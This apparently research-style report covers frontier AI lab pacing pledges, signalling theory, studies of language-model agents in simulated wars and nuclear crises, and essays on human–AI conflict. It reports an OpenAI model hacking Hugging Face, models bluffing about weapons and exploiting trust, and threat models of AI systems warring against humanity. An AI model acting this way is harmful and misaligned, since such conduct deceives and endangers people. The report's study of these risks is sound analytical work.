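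Anthropic also pledged to slow down only if every rival did the same. The techtrenches.dev essay calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival will always refuse. The odds are poor when there are many rivals. Even if each of four rivals independently has an 80% chance of joining, the pledge has only a 41% chance of taking effect.

Kydd's game also shows that signing a binding agreement can reveal nothing about who can be trusted later. Suppose both players can sign an agreement to cooperate in the first round if the other signs too. With α at 1, a hostile player that signs gets $0.67 in that round if the other player also signs and $0.33 if it doesn't. One that refuses gets $0.33 either way. Hostile players therefore sign as readily as benign ones.

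Such a pledge can still be useful as a contract, because it gets even hostile players to cooperate while it binds them. For this to work, each side must be able to see whether the other is complying. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter saying that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the tools to slow the whole frontier don't exist yet. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

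### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would use the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Anthropic would extend the delay if the work wasn't good enough by January. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 technical staff from frontier development to projects that included alignment.

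Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days.

He described six weeks as very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

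The waiting period could matter more. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to make their own estimates for superintelligence. Both sets of estimates assume that developers follow the rule for as long as AI is speeding up its own development.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
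|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

The two sets rely on the same model, so they are not independent evidence. Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are modest because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

Kydd's formula gives a rough idea of how informative these measures are. Suppose the real test is whether a developer would accept a slowdown of a year, which is about the least that Amodei hopes pacing could achieve. If time is a fair measure of the stakes, a three-day delay is a first step with α at about 0.008. A hostile developer would willingly imitate it if rivals thought there was at least a 0.4% chance that the developer was benign. For a delay of 37 days, that threshold is about 5%. So the 14-day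 wait would be the stronger signal if Anthropic kept to it, but both are small compared with what they are meant to lead to.

A rival that cares about market share might instead learn from the six weeks that Anthropic was willing to give up some commercial ground, even if superintelligence arrived at nearly the same time. Holding Mythos back was probably stronger evidence of that willingness, since Amodei said Anthropic had likely lost a significant part of a lead of several months by doing so. But delaying a release doesn't stop a company from using the model in its own research.

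### How rivals and critics read it

Readers of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post by StanislavKrym (2026), disagreed about whether the delay was real. One suspected that Anthropic had finished pretraining one generation of models and moved its computing power to later training stages, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake delay. A third pointed to the transfer of staff and the work on security as separate sacrifices. The disagreement is hard to settle because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when pretraining begins.

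There is some evidence that Anthropic changed its plans. According to the techtrenches.dev essay, the prospectus the company filed on 26 October had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month". False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so even this critic accepts that some plans changed. The essay also notes that the company's commercial releases arrived on schedule, including two new models shortly before its shares began trading.

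Anthropic may even have gained from announcing the delay. Its shares closed 15.9% higher that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Index funds also had to buy the shares that day, so the announcement may not have been the cause. But if investors do reward such announcements, a hostile developer would make them too.

Amodei is counting on a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices help Anthropic recruit staff and competitors copy those practices to keep up. In Kydd's model, a signal is less informative when every type of sender benefits from sending it. But Amodei wants rivals to adopt the practices whether or not their motives are benign.

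An act that reassures an American competitor can look hostile to China. After Amodei's first essay on pacing in September committed Anthropic to admitting independent evaluators, OpenAI promised to admit them too. But according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI. Amodei's essays give Chinese readers some grounds for suspicion, because they call for cooperation on safety while supporting limits on chip exports to China.

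Lifland thinks a much larger step would be needed to influence China. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating. An American slowdown might reduce the country's lead less than many people expect, because it would also give Chinese developers less to follow. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work so closely. A benign United States would therefore give up less by slowing down, but this also makes its restraint less convincing to China.

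OpenAI had slowed down before Anthropic did. In July 2026, one of its internal models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for success, on its latest models intended for deployment. The company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI's new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

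These measures were expensive, but a hostile developer would also want to stop its models from breaking into other companies. Restraint after an accident is therefore weaker evidence of a developer's intentions than restraint without one. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that OpenAI had disclosed too little about the hack for outsiders to judge whether the new protections were adequate.

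### Letting outsiders check

Inspection can make up for a signal that pretenders can easily copy. In the second round of Kydd's game, a benign player does at least as well by cooperating as by defecting if it believes the other player is at least 50% likely to be benign. Suppose 100 of 300 developers are benign and slow down, while the other 200 only pretend to. If inspectors expose half of the pretenders and never accuse an honest developer, 100 pretenders and 100 honest developers remain, which just meets the 50% threshold. If only 10% of developers were benign, inspectors would have to expose about 89% of the pretenders.

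Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff employee-like access to its premises and researchers. thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is giving evaluators everything an employee would see, because both have trade secrets to protect. Mother Jones points out that this access depends on company policy and that the arrangement is much less independent than bank supervision. An evaluator who can lose access by publishing bad news gives a rival only weak assurance. Amodei's proposed law would require every frontier company to admit evaluators, which would remove part of this problem.

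Trade secrets are less of an obstacle to proving restraint than to proving strength. A company may have to reveal how it doubled the speed of its research to convince a rival that it did, but it can show that a training run hasn't started by having a trusted evaluator confirm it. It could also give an auditor its training schedule before announcing a delay, so that the auditor could later confirm the date had moved without revealing what the company planned to train.

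Auditors could also check how developers use their computing power. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their chips and that an independent auditor verify the figures. In their example, a company spends 64% of its computing on making models more capable, 19% on serving customers and 4% on other research, such as safety. They roughly estimate that limiting the share spent on making models more capable to 15% from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration in AI progress by a year.

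This would be a much better signal than a private change of schedule. A developer that gave up most of its capability research would lose something a hostile developer badly wants, and the audit would show whether it had done so. Such figures for November and December 2026 would have shown outsiders whether Anthropic's delay reduced its work on new capabilities or only moved the computing power to a different stage of training.

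The method depends on how the auditor classifies research. Teaching a model to find flaws in software, for example, could count as security work or as a new capability. Anthropic's 14-day rule has the same weakness because the company decides which projects are exempt. The auditor also has to know about all the chips a developer uses, including any it rents abroad. A foreign government has little reason to trust an auditor chosen by the company or by Washington, so reassuring China would probably require inspectors that both China and the United States accept.

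## How do language-model agents behave in simulated crises?

Language-model agents often escalate in simulated crises. As theory predicts, they fight more when they know when a game will end and less when they can send each other messages. But how often they fight depends heavily on which model is playing and what the game rewards. None of these simulations compares the same crisis with capabilities visible and with them hidden, so we still don't know whether secrecy would restrain AI agents as it restrained students in the arms race game.

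### Attack or do nothing

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) uses the simplest design. Two copies of a language model choose in each period whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ends as soon as either attacks. The prompt ranks the four outcomes from best to worst without scoring them: attacking a passive rival, mutual restraint, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the rival attacks.

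Chupilkin ran 320 games with four models: OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Sonnet. Each model played 20 games of each of four versions. In the baseline, the agents did not know how many periods there would be, although the program always stopped after ten. In the other versions, Chupilkin added a third agent, told the agents that there would be exactly ten periods, or let them send messages. The table shows the share of games that ended in war.

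| Version | All models | GPT-5 | Gemini | GPT-5 Mini | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 65% | 95% | 90% | 75% | 0% |
| Three agents | 81.3% | 100% | 100% | 95% | 30% |
| Known end | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Messages | 42.5% | 90% | 50% | 30% | 0% |

The models differed greatly in how readily they fought, but no rule change made some more likely to fight and others less likely. Sonnet changed the most, going from no wars in the baseline to a war in every game once it knew when the game would end.

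The agents in this game are equally strong and see the same ranking of outcomes. Neither agent knows what the other will do or, except in the known-end version, how long the game will last, but they have no hidden capabilities. Chupilkin leaves private information about capability and resolve to future work. The game also can't show whether agents attack out of fear or greed, because a successful attack produces the best outcome. In the first-strike game, people attacked although they gained no money by it.

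### Why most wars began at once

Of the 52 wars in the baseline, 51 began in the first period. One likely reason is that the prompt doesn't say whether the agents collect a payoff once or in every period. Suppose the four outcomes are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. If only one outcome counts, attacking is better whatever the rival does. If points add up over ten periods, lasting peace is worth 20 points. Doing nothing is then better against a rival that will either attack immediately or never attack, as long as the chance that it never attacks is above about 6%.

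An agent could therefore reasonably choose either policy at the start. If both chose restraint, each peaceful period gave them more reason to continue.

The agents' written reasons fit this account. GPT-5 wrote that attacking ruled out the worst outcome, while Sonnet wrote that restraint was a way to find out whether the two sides could cooperate. Chupilkin classified 50.8% of the baseline entries as arguments for cooperating when the end is unknown, and 27.9% as arguments for precaution or pre-emption.

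These percentages overstate how peaceful the agents were, because a peaceful game produced 20 entries and a game with an immediate war produced only two. The 28 peaceful games therefore supplied about 84% of the text. Chupilkin also warns that the agents wrote these explanations on request, and that the explanations may not reveal what caused a choice.

When the agents knew when the game would end, many of them used backward induction, which means reasoning from the last round to the first, as in the theory of the arms race game. They concluded that they should attack from the start. An agent attacked in the first period in 60 of the 80 games, and only one game stayed peaceful until the tenth period.

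### What a third agent and a message channel changed

A third agent makes war more likely even if no agent becomes more aggressive, because one more agent can start it. War broke out in 75% of two-agent games with GPT-5 Mini, the rate expected if each agent independently attacked half the time. With three such agents, the expected rate would be 87.5%, but war broke out in 95% of games. Across all four models, the share of agents that attacked rose from 49% with one rival to 62% with two, so agents also became more aggressive.

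When agents could send each other messages, the share that attacked fell to 26%. Most of the effect must have come from knowing that a channel existed, or from writing a message for a rival to read, because agents could not read each other's messages until the second period. The share of games with a war in the first period still fell, from 64% without messages to 41% with them, and 33 of the 34 wars in the version with messages began in that period. Chupilkin instead credits signalling and reciprocity.

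Peace was only slightly more durable when agents could communicate than in the baseline, where they could not. Their messages may still have helped to keep the peace later. In one game, for example, GPT-5 proposed that neither side should attack without announcing it one period in advance.

Messages don't have a consistent effect on cooperation in other games. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Start Talking*, ran 26,880 games with GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. They used four standard games about cooperation, including the prisoner's dilemma, none of which simulated a crisis. They told each agent to be cooperative or selfish. In some versions the agents could write to each other in English, and in others they could send only ten numbers with no agreed meaning.

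The agents tended to fill their messages with numbers from the payoffs. In one game, a cooperative agent often repeated 3, its reward if both cooperated, while a selfish one answered with a string of 5s, its reward for exploiting a cooperative partner. Buscemi and colleagues tested whether the numbers an agent received were statistically linked to its choice. In single-round games, they found a link in 21 of 60 combinations of model, game and personality, compared with about three expected by chance. When a program supplied random numbers instead, they found no link in any of 53 combinations.

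But this link doesn't establish that the agents had developed a shared code. It was about as common when the researchers asked the agents for random numbers without mentioning communication. In another game, the cooperative agent cooperated nine times and defected nine times after the same exchange of numbers.

The effect of a communication channel also depended on the model. In the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, selfish DeepSeek agents cooperated 18% of the time when they could write in English and 96% of the time when they exchanged numbers, including random ones. When a cooperative GPT-4o agent met a selfish one, cooperation was 53% with English and 19% with numbers. A hotline between AI agents might therefore stabilise some pairs of models and destabilise others.

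### A nuclear crisis with separate words and actions

Payne built a much richer simulation, in which two fictional nuclear powers compete for territory. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against itself.

On every turn, a model assesses the situation, predicts its rival's move, announces an intention and then chooses an action, which may differ from what it announced. Both sides move at the same time, so each learns what the other announced and did only afterwards. The 30 available actions range from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Payne scores them from −95 to 1,000, but the models see only verbal descriptions.

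The side that escalates further gains territory in proportion to how much further it escalates, and a large enough lead wins the game. The models receive estimates of both sides' forces each turn, so they mainly lack information about each other's intentions and resolve. The wins in the table exclude self-play games.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average action without a deadline | Average action with a deadline | Actions that matched the signal | Average forecast error |
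|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 | 72% | 85 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 | 75% | 97 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 | 50% | 149 |

When Claude's actions differed from its signals, they were usually more aggressive. GPT-5.2's were more often milder, and Gemini's were milder about as often as they were more aggressive. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but at most of the nuclear levels they went further than its signals 60–70% of the time. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust when little is at stake and exploiting it later.

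Some of that contrast may come from the scoring. An action matches its signal if the two are within 50 points, and all conventional warfare falls between 50 and 100. A model that announces border clashes (60) and then launches an all-out conventional war (100) therefore counts as honest. Most neighbouring nuclear options are at least 75 points apart, so going one step beyond the signal usually counts as a mismatch.

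### Good forecasts, costly surprises

GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate how far its rivals would escalate, by 43 points on average. Gemini overestimated its rivals' escalation by 55 points. Claude had almost no bias, but it failed to predict the move that lost it a game. On turn 11 of 12, when Claude was close to outright victory, it interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

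Gemini made a similar mistake against GPT-5.2. It wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated empty warnings might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but still forecast only a nuclear threat. The models could describe a danger without giving it enough weight in their predictions.

Payne describes GPT-5.2 as having exploited its reputation for restraint. In the game that best illustrates this, the turn-by-turn record lists a signal of 725 and an action of 1,000 for the decisive attack. But GPT-5.2 had chosen the 725 it announced, and an accident raised the action. The attack surprised its rival because the rival had relied on GPT-5.2's past behaviour, not because GPT-5.2 had lied about that move.

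### What did the deadlines change?

Twelve of the games had a deadline, a fixed turn at which the side with more territory would win. GPT-5.2 was far more aggressive in these games than in open-ended ones, while the other two models' average actions barely changed. GPT-5.2 passed the level of a tactical nuclear strike in all eight of its deadline games, compared with 17% of its open-ended ones.

A deadline gives a losing player less reason to hold back. In the game about mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 reasoned on the final turn that it was behind and would have no later chance to recover. It used a nuclear weapon and won. The laggards in Stafford and colleagues' model also gamble because they expect to lose anyway. The simulation makes the gamble more attractive because the game ends before the rival can retaliate, and a win counts the same with or without a nuclear exchange.

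But Payne changed the story as well as the deadline. The open-ended games were about alliances and rising powers. In one of the deadline scenarios, leaders were told that whoever struck first would probably survive, and in another, that defeat could mean execution. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the deadline's effect from the story's. However, GPT-5.2 held back in earlier runs of the first-strike scenario that had no enforced deadline, which is some evidence that the deadline itself mattered.

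### Threats that failed and concessions nobody made

The models issued 285 explicit conditional threats, and the rival de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 and Claude 34, with similar success rates. Rivals de-escalated after 25% of actions at or above the lowest nuclear level, which is an announcement that nuclear weapons are under consideration. For actions at or above a tactical strike, Payne gives the rate as 18% in the text but 14% (4 of 28) in a table.

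Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred. To be sure of that, we would need to know how often rivals de-escalated without being threatened. Threats would be helping if that rate were 10% of turns, but making matters worse if it were 40%.

Payne also argues that high credibility can speed up a conflict, citing a game in which two copies of Claude believed each other's threats and finished in seven turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but they played for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. Each pair played one game, so the results are better evidence that the models differ than that credibility is dangerous.

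The ladder includes eight concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action a model took was returning to the starting positions, which made up 6.9% of choices. The rules probably explain much of this, because a concession loses ground to any rival that concedes less and brings nothing in return, such as a lasting settlement or lives saved. In Fearon's model, a state can accept a smaller share and still be better off than if it had fought. Payne's simulation has no equivalent bargain, so it doesn't show whether the models would have accepted one.

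### Choices and accidents

Three games included full strategic nuclear war. Gemini chose it deliberately in one, on the fourth turn of the first-strike scenario. GPT-5.2 reached it by accident in the other two, after choosing a final nuclear warning in one and a series of tactical strikes in the other.

When a player chose an action at a nuclear level, the accident rule had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher. Only that player knew that the change was unintended. Accidents occurred on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games.

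Payne also reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, which overstates how often models decided to use nuclear weapons. The figure includes every action scored at 450 or above, and two of the options above 450 are threats to attack cities rather than attacks. Accidents may have raised other actions to 450 or above, as they raised GPT-5.2's actions to the top of the escalation ladder.

No model told its rival that an escalation had been an accident, although the models were prompted to consider doing so. Some treated their own accidents as useful, reasoning that the rival would see them as more willing to take risks. The rivals interpreted the accidents as deliberate aggression.

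It was often sensible to assume that a rival's unexpected escalation was deliberate, although Payne calls this a bias. If a rival deliberately exceeds its signals on 60% of its nuclear-level turns, as Claude did at the highest levels, and accidents affect 10% of turns, only about 16% of its unexpected escalations involve an accident. If it deliberately exceeds its signals on only 10% of turns, the share rises to about 53%. A state with an honest record therefore has some protection when an accident happens, which it loses if it bluffs habitually.

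### What changed after the first simulations?

The best-known early study is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, by Rivera and colleagues (2024). Five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2, each ran eight imaginary countries through a two-week crisis. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that every model escalated at first, although peaceful actions were more common than aggressive ones, and that most models occasionally took violent or nuclear action. GPT-4-Base was the most aggressive, and it was the only model that had not been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people rate highly.

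*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and barely adjusted to differences between opponents.

Payne's models did distinguish between their opponents, describing Claude as opportunistic and Gemini as erratic, and they planned over many turns. It is hard to say how much of this progress came from better models, because Payne also asked for a written assessment and a forecast before every decision, which gave the models more opportunity to show such reasoning.

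### Turning escalation down

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) replayed the neutral scenario from Rivera and colleagues' study to see whether ordinary users could make a model less aggressive. They ran each version ten times on Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training.

The first intervention was to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 reduced the average escalation score by 38%, and lowering it to 0.01 reduced the score by 48%. In a simplified example, a model that has a 90% chance of choosing a peaceful option and a 10% chance of choosing an attack at a temperature of 1 would have only about a 1% chance of attacking at 0.5. Lowering the temperature is mathematically the same as raising λ in quantal response equilibrium, except that the model's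 scores for each option come from its training rather than from the payoffs of a game. It would make attacks more likely if attacking were already the model's most likely choice.

Elbaum and Panter also changed the model's instructions. Asking the model to write down strategies for de-escalation before it acted reduced the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear actions. Asking it to balance its goals against the risk of provoking others reduced the score by 28%, and giving it a short summary of research on escalation reduced it by 8%.

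These are large effects for such small changes, but every country in the simulation received the same instruction, so a cautious agent never faced an aggressive one. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2's restraint led its rivals to push harder, and GPT-5.2 lost every game against another model. Elbaum and Panter also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so we can't tell how much harder escalating less made those goals to achieve.

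### One question or a whole crisis?

Models look much less dangerous when researchers ask them standalone questions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) gave eight models 76 short scenarios about escalation and asked them to choose from five options. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers, but chose to threaten nuclear force in 8–22%.

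The contrast with Payne's 95% arises partly because Payne counted games, while Jensen and colleagues counted answers. Even if each side had only a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, about 36% of 11-turn games would include nuclear use. Payne's models made roughly 650 choices, and between 4% and 11% of them were at or above the level of a tactical strike. That is still more than Jensen and colleagues found, but the difference is far smaller than the one between the headline figures.

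Both studies included GPT-5.2. In the benchmark, telling it that its state's survival was at risk and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised its rate of nuclear threats and use by only 4.2 percentage points. In Payne's games, it also faced a losing position, an approaching deadline and a rival that kept escalating. A test made up of single questions could easily miss behaviour that appears only under such pressure.

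### A war game with a hidden bomb programme

*Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) had 15 models play a war game, including newer ones such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. In each game, two models build mines and armies on a small map, and each sees only what is near its own units and buildings. A player can win by destroying the enemy base with tanks or with a nuclear weapon. Building the weapon requires uranium, and neither side can ever see how much the other has.

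Nuclear attacks decided 46 of the 54 matches, including 28 of the 36 that used the later rules. The models accepted 1 of 14 peace offers and 3 of 46 ceasefire offers. In every match decided by a nuclear attack, the winner launched once and the loser never did.

This doesn't show that the models ignored deterrence, because a launch stays secret until the end of the turn and the loser has nothing to respond to. A player who is ready to launch also has little reason to wait, since launching wins the game unless its rival launches on the same turn. The losers had probably not finished their weapons.

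The scoring explains most of the refusals to make peace. A win is worth 3 points, a draw 1 and a defeat nothing, so a player does better by refusing peace whenever it has more than a one in three chance of winning. In an even match, both sides should refuse. A ceasefire is also risky because it stops tanks but still allows either side to finish and launch its bomb.

The only peace agreement depended on hidden uranium stocks. DeepSeek V4 Pro had 24 units, one short of the 25 needed for a launch, but it told GLM 5.2 that it had 25 and demanded a draw. GLM 5.2, which had only 11, couldn't check the claim, found the threat credible and accepted. Since uranium is secret in every match, Ricci's results can't show whether the models would have agreed to peace more often if they could have seen each other's stocks.

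### Strategy, imitation or the rules?

The rules of the simulations best explain the lack of concessions and the rejected peace offers. Both Payne's and Ricci's games reward winning and barely penalize the destruction it takes, if at all. A model that escalates in them may be playing the game well, so its escalation is weak evidence of what it would do if it understood that people would die. But the rules can't explain why GPT-5.2 stayed restrained through entire games that it was losing, when Claude exploited the same rules. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's training from human feedback is responsible. GPT-4-Base's aggression in the earlier study fits that idea, but only OpenAI could test it properly.

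Some behaviour looks more like imitation of training texts than strategic calculation. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models make one decision at the end of an escalating crisis, and only the language varies. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. A strategic calculation would give the same answer in both languages. The models may have absorbed different attitudes to nuclear weapons from Japanese writing, although uneven safety training or weaker reasoning in Japanese could also explain the difference.

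In otherwise identical scenarios from Jensen and colleagues, models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. The models could be imitating what people write about North Korea, or the difference could be sensible advice for a state with a different nuclear doctrine.

Payne's simulation gave the models characters to play, which makes their statements hard to interpret. One leader's profile describes him as unpredictable, with a style that is "intuitive with bravado". Gemini used the same phrase when it explained that it was being unpredictable on purpose. Payne treats this as a sign of self-awareness, but Gemini could have been playing the part. Payne replies that each model kept its distinctive style when it switched sides. This shows that the profiles didn't determine everything, but they could still have had some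 influence.

The best evidence for strategic reasoning is Chupilkin's known-end version, because the researcher changed only what the agents knew about the length of the game. Even Sonnet, which never attacked in the baseline, fought every time in this version. This is consistent with backward induction, but that is a textbook argument, so a model could reproduce it without working out what its particular rival would do. The models in Payne's simulation did study their rivals and often forecast their behaviour well, but they struggled when a rival's behaviour suddenly changed.

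The same company's models can also look peaceful in one game and aggressive in another. Anthropic's Sonnet was the least warlike model in Chupilkin's study, while Claude Sonnet 4 was hawkish in Payne's. OpenAI's GPT-5 attacked in nearly every one of Chupilkin's games, while GPT-5.2 was the most restrained model in Payne's open-ended ones. Differences between the model versions may explain some of this, but the models also faced different tasks in the two studies. A developer can't rely on an agent's record in one game to predict how it would behave in a different crisis.

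## Would more capable AI agents avoid conflict?

More capable AI agents would probably fight less often by mistake, but greater capability alone wouldn't remove the two main causes of war in Fearon's model, private information and commitment problems. Software agents might eventually overcome both by inspecting each other's code, but current systems can't do this reliably. Code inspection would also do much less to prevent a war between AI systems and humans.

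### Why able agents might find a bargain

Fighting destroys resources, so two agents that agree on the odds and can trust each other should prefer some deal to a fight. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, shows that this holds even if the prize is indivisible. Suppose the prize is worth 100, the first agent would win a fight 60% of the time, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. The agents could run a simulated war that they both trust and give the whole prize to the winner. The first agent would then get 60 on average instead of 50, and the second would get 40 instead of 30.

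Better reasoning would help the agents build the simulator. But its results are only as accurate as the information the agents put into it, and each would gain by exaggerating its strength. The loser also has a reason to break the deal. If the second agent loses the simulation, it gets nothing, while a real fight is still worth 30 to it.

### Would humans and AI systems go to war?

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that both problems would be especially severe between humans and AI systems that have conflicting goals, can plan strategically and are roughly as powerful as humans. Vastly stronger systems would lose almost nothing by fighting, so they would have little reason to bargain. AI systems wouldn't need a government to start a war, because loosely coordinated systems could fight as guerrillas.

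Goldstein expects humans and AI to disagree about who would win a war between them. Nobody can convert an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of victory, and there would be no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. Biological weapons might be useless against software, and AI systems can behave unpredictably in new situations. He accepts that this uncertainty alone might not cause disagreement, since both sides could find victory equally hard to predict. But they might analyse the evidence differently, and humans who see AI as a docile tool might feel certain of winning.

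In his version of the bargaining model, war destroys a share of the prize. If each side has a 50% chance of winning and war destroys 20%, fighting is worth 40% of the prize to each, so both prefer any split between 40–60 and 60–40. A deal is impossible only if the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 125%. If humans are certain of victory, no deal is possible when the AI systems put their own chance at 50%, for a total of 150%, but one is still possible when they put it at 20%, for a total of 120%. Human overconfidence would cause a war only if the AI systems were fairly optimistic too. Great uncertainty could also make both sides pessimistic, which would make a deal easier.

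Second, Goldstein argues that AI systems would quickly become more powerful, giving humans a motive for preventive war. He expects this because models improve predictably with more data and computing power, sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and may help build their successors. Some compromises would also shift power. AI systems would become weaker if they accepted an off switch and stronger if humans let them improve themselves.

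This is probably Goldstein's strongest point. But the first reason is weaker than it looks, because the predictable improvement is in how well a model predicts data, not in its chance of winning a war. Humans could also slow the shift by controlling chips and training, which a state facing a rising rival usually can't do. Goldstein recommends capping the growth of AI capabilities and limiting the use of AI to improve AI. He cites Fearon's later work, which suggests that rational rivals can keep renegotiating if power shifts gradually. But a cap would have to bind every developer, and each would have a competitive reason to break it.

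### Could the two sides limit a war?

Goldstein's third concern is that a war would escalate because the two sides would lack focal points, which are obvious stopping places that each side expects the other to respect. Human enemies can use coastlines, or the distinction between soldiers and civilians, as limits. AI systems may have no civilians or cities that humans could spare in exchange for the AIs sparing theirs, and the AIs' data centres may be inside human cities.

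In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if both wage total war. If only one side limits the war, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. A side should therefore limit the war only if it thinks its enemy is at least 50% likely to do the same. Focal points give each side that confidence without negotiation.

However, a lack of focal points might explain why a war escalates, but it doesn't explain why one would start. If both sides expect a total war, fighting becomes less attractive, which widens the range of peaceful deals they would accept. AI systems trained on human writing would also know the human conventions for limiting war, and they would have data centres and power plants that humans could agree not to attack.

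Goldstein suggests that humans deliberately create focal points, for example by giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica or publishing a "price list" that matches each human city to a computing cluster. To reduce disagreement about strength, he recommends better capability tests, war games and AI systems that analyse evidence as humans do. He also suggests making AI systems citizens of democracies or founding a democratic AI state, because democracies have rarely fought each other.

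These remedies conflict with one another. An AI state could sign a treaty, but its territory and government would also let it fight a larger war. Goldstein also suggests varying the designs of AI systems so that they struggle to coordinate against humans, but systems that can't coordinate can't collectively promise peace either. The evidence that human democracies keep the peace with one another comes from countries whose voters suffer the harms of war, and AI voters might not.

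### Changing the game with trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that the law could change the incentives to fight. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which humanity and an AGI system can each attack or ignore the other. The illustrative payoffs below have that structure, with the human payoff first.

| | AI ignores | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans ignore | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
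| Humans attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

One response to this dilemma would be to promise AI systems basic protections, such as a right not to suffer. In a LawAI commentary, Salib and Goldstein argue that humans couldn't credibly promise to honour such rights as AI became more capable, and that even a credible promise would solve only some versions of the dilemma. A forum summary, *Beyond control the strategic case for AI rights*, adds that each gain in security for the AI system would take some control away from humans.

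They propose giving AI systems rights to own property and make contracts, so that the two sides can trade. If trade in the example is worth 1 a year to each side as long as neither attacks, a side that expects more than two years of trade does better by ignoring a peaceful partner, because peace is worth more than the 5 it could get by attacking. It would still attack if it expected to be attacked, since 1 is better than 0, so trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it.

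The trade also has to remain valuable. If AI systems learned to produce everything they bought from humans, they would lose little by attacking. Humans could repeal property rights as easily as protections against suffering, so the rights are credible only while humans gain more from trading than from seizing what AI systems own. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, a critique of the model, objects that the model treats each side as a single player with two choices. One government or one AI system might attack while the others were still benefiting from trade.

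### How private information blocks a deal

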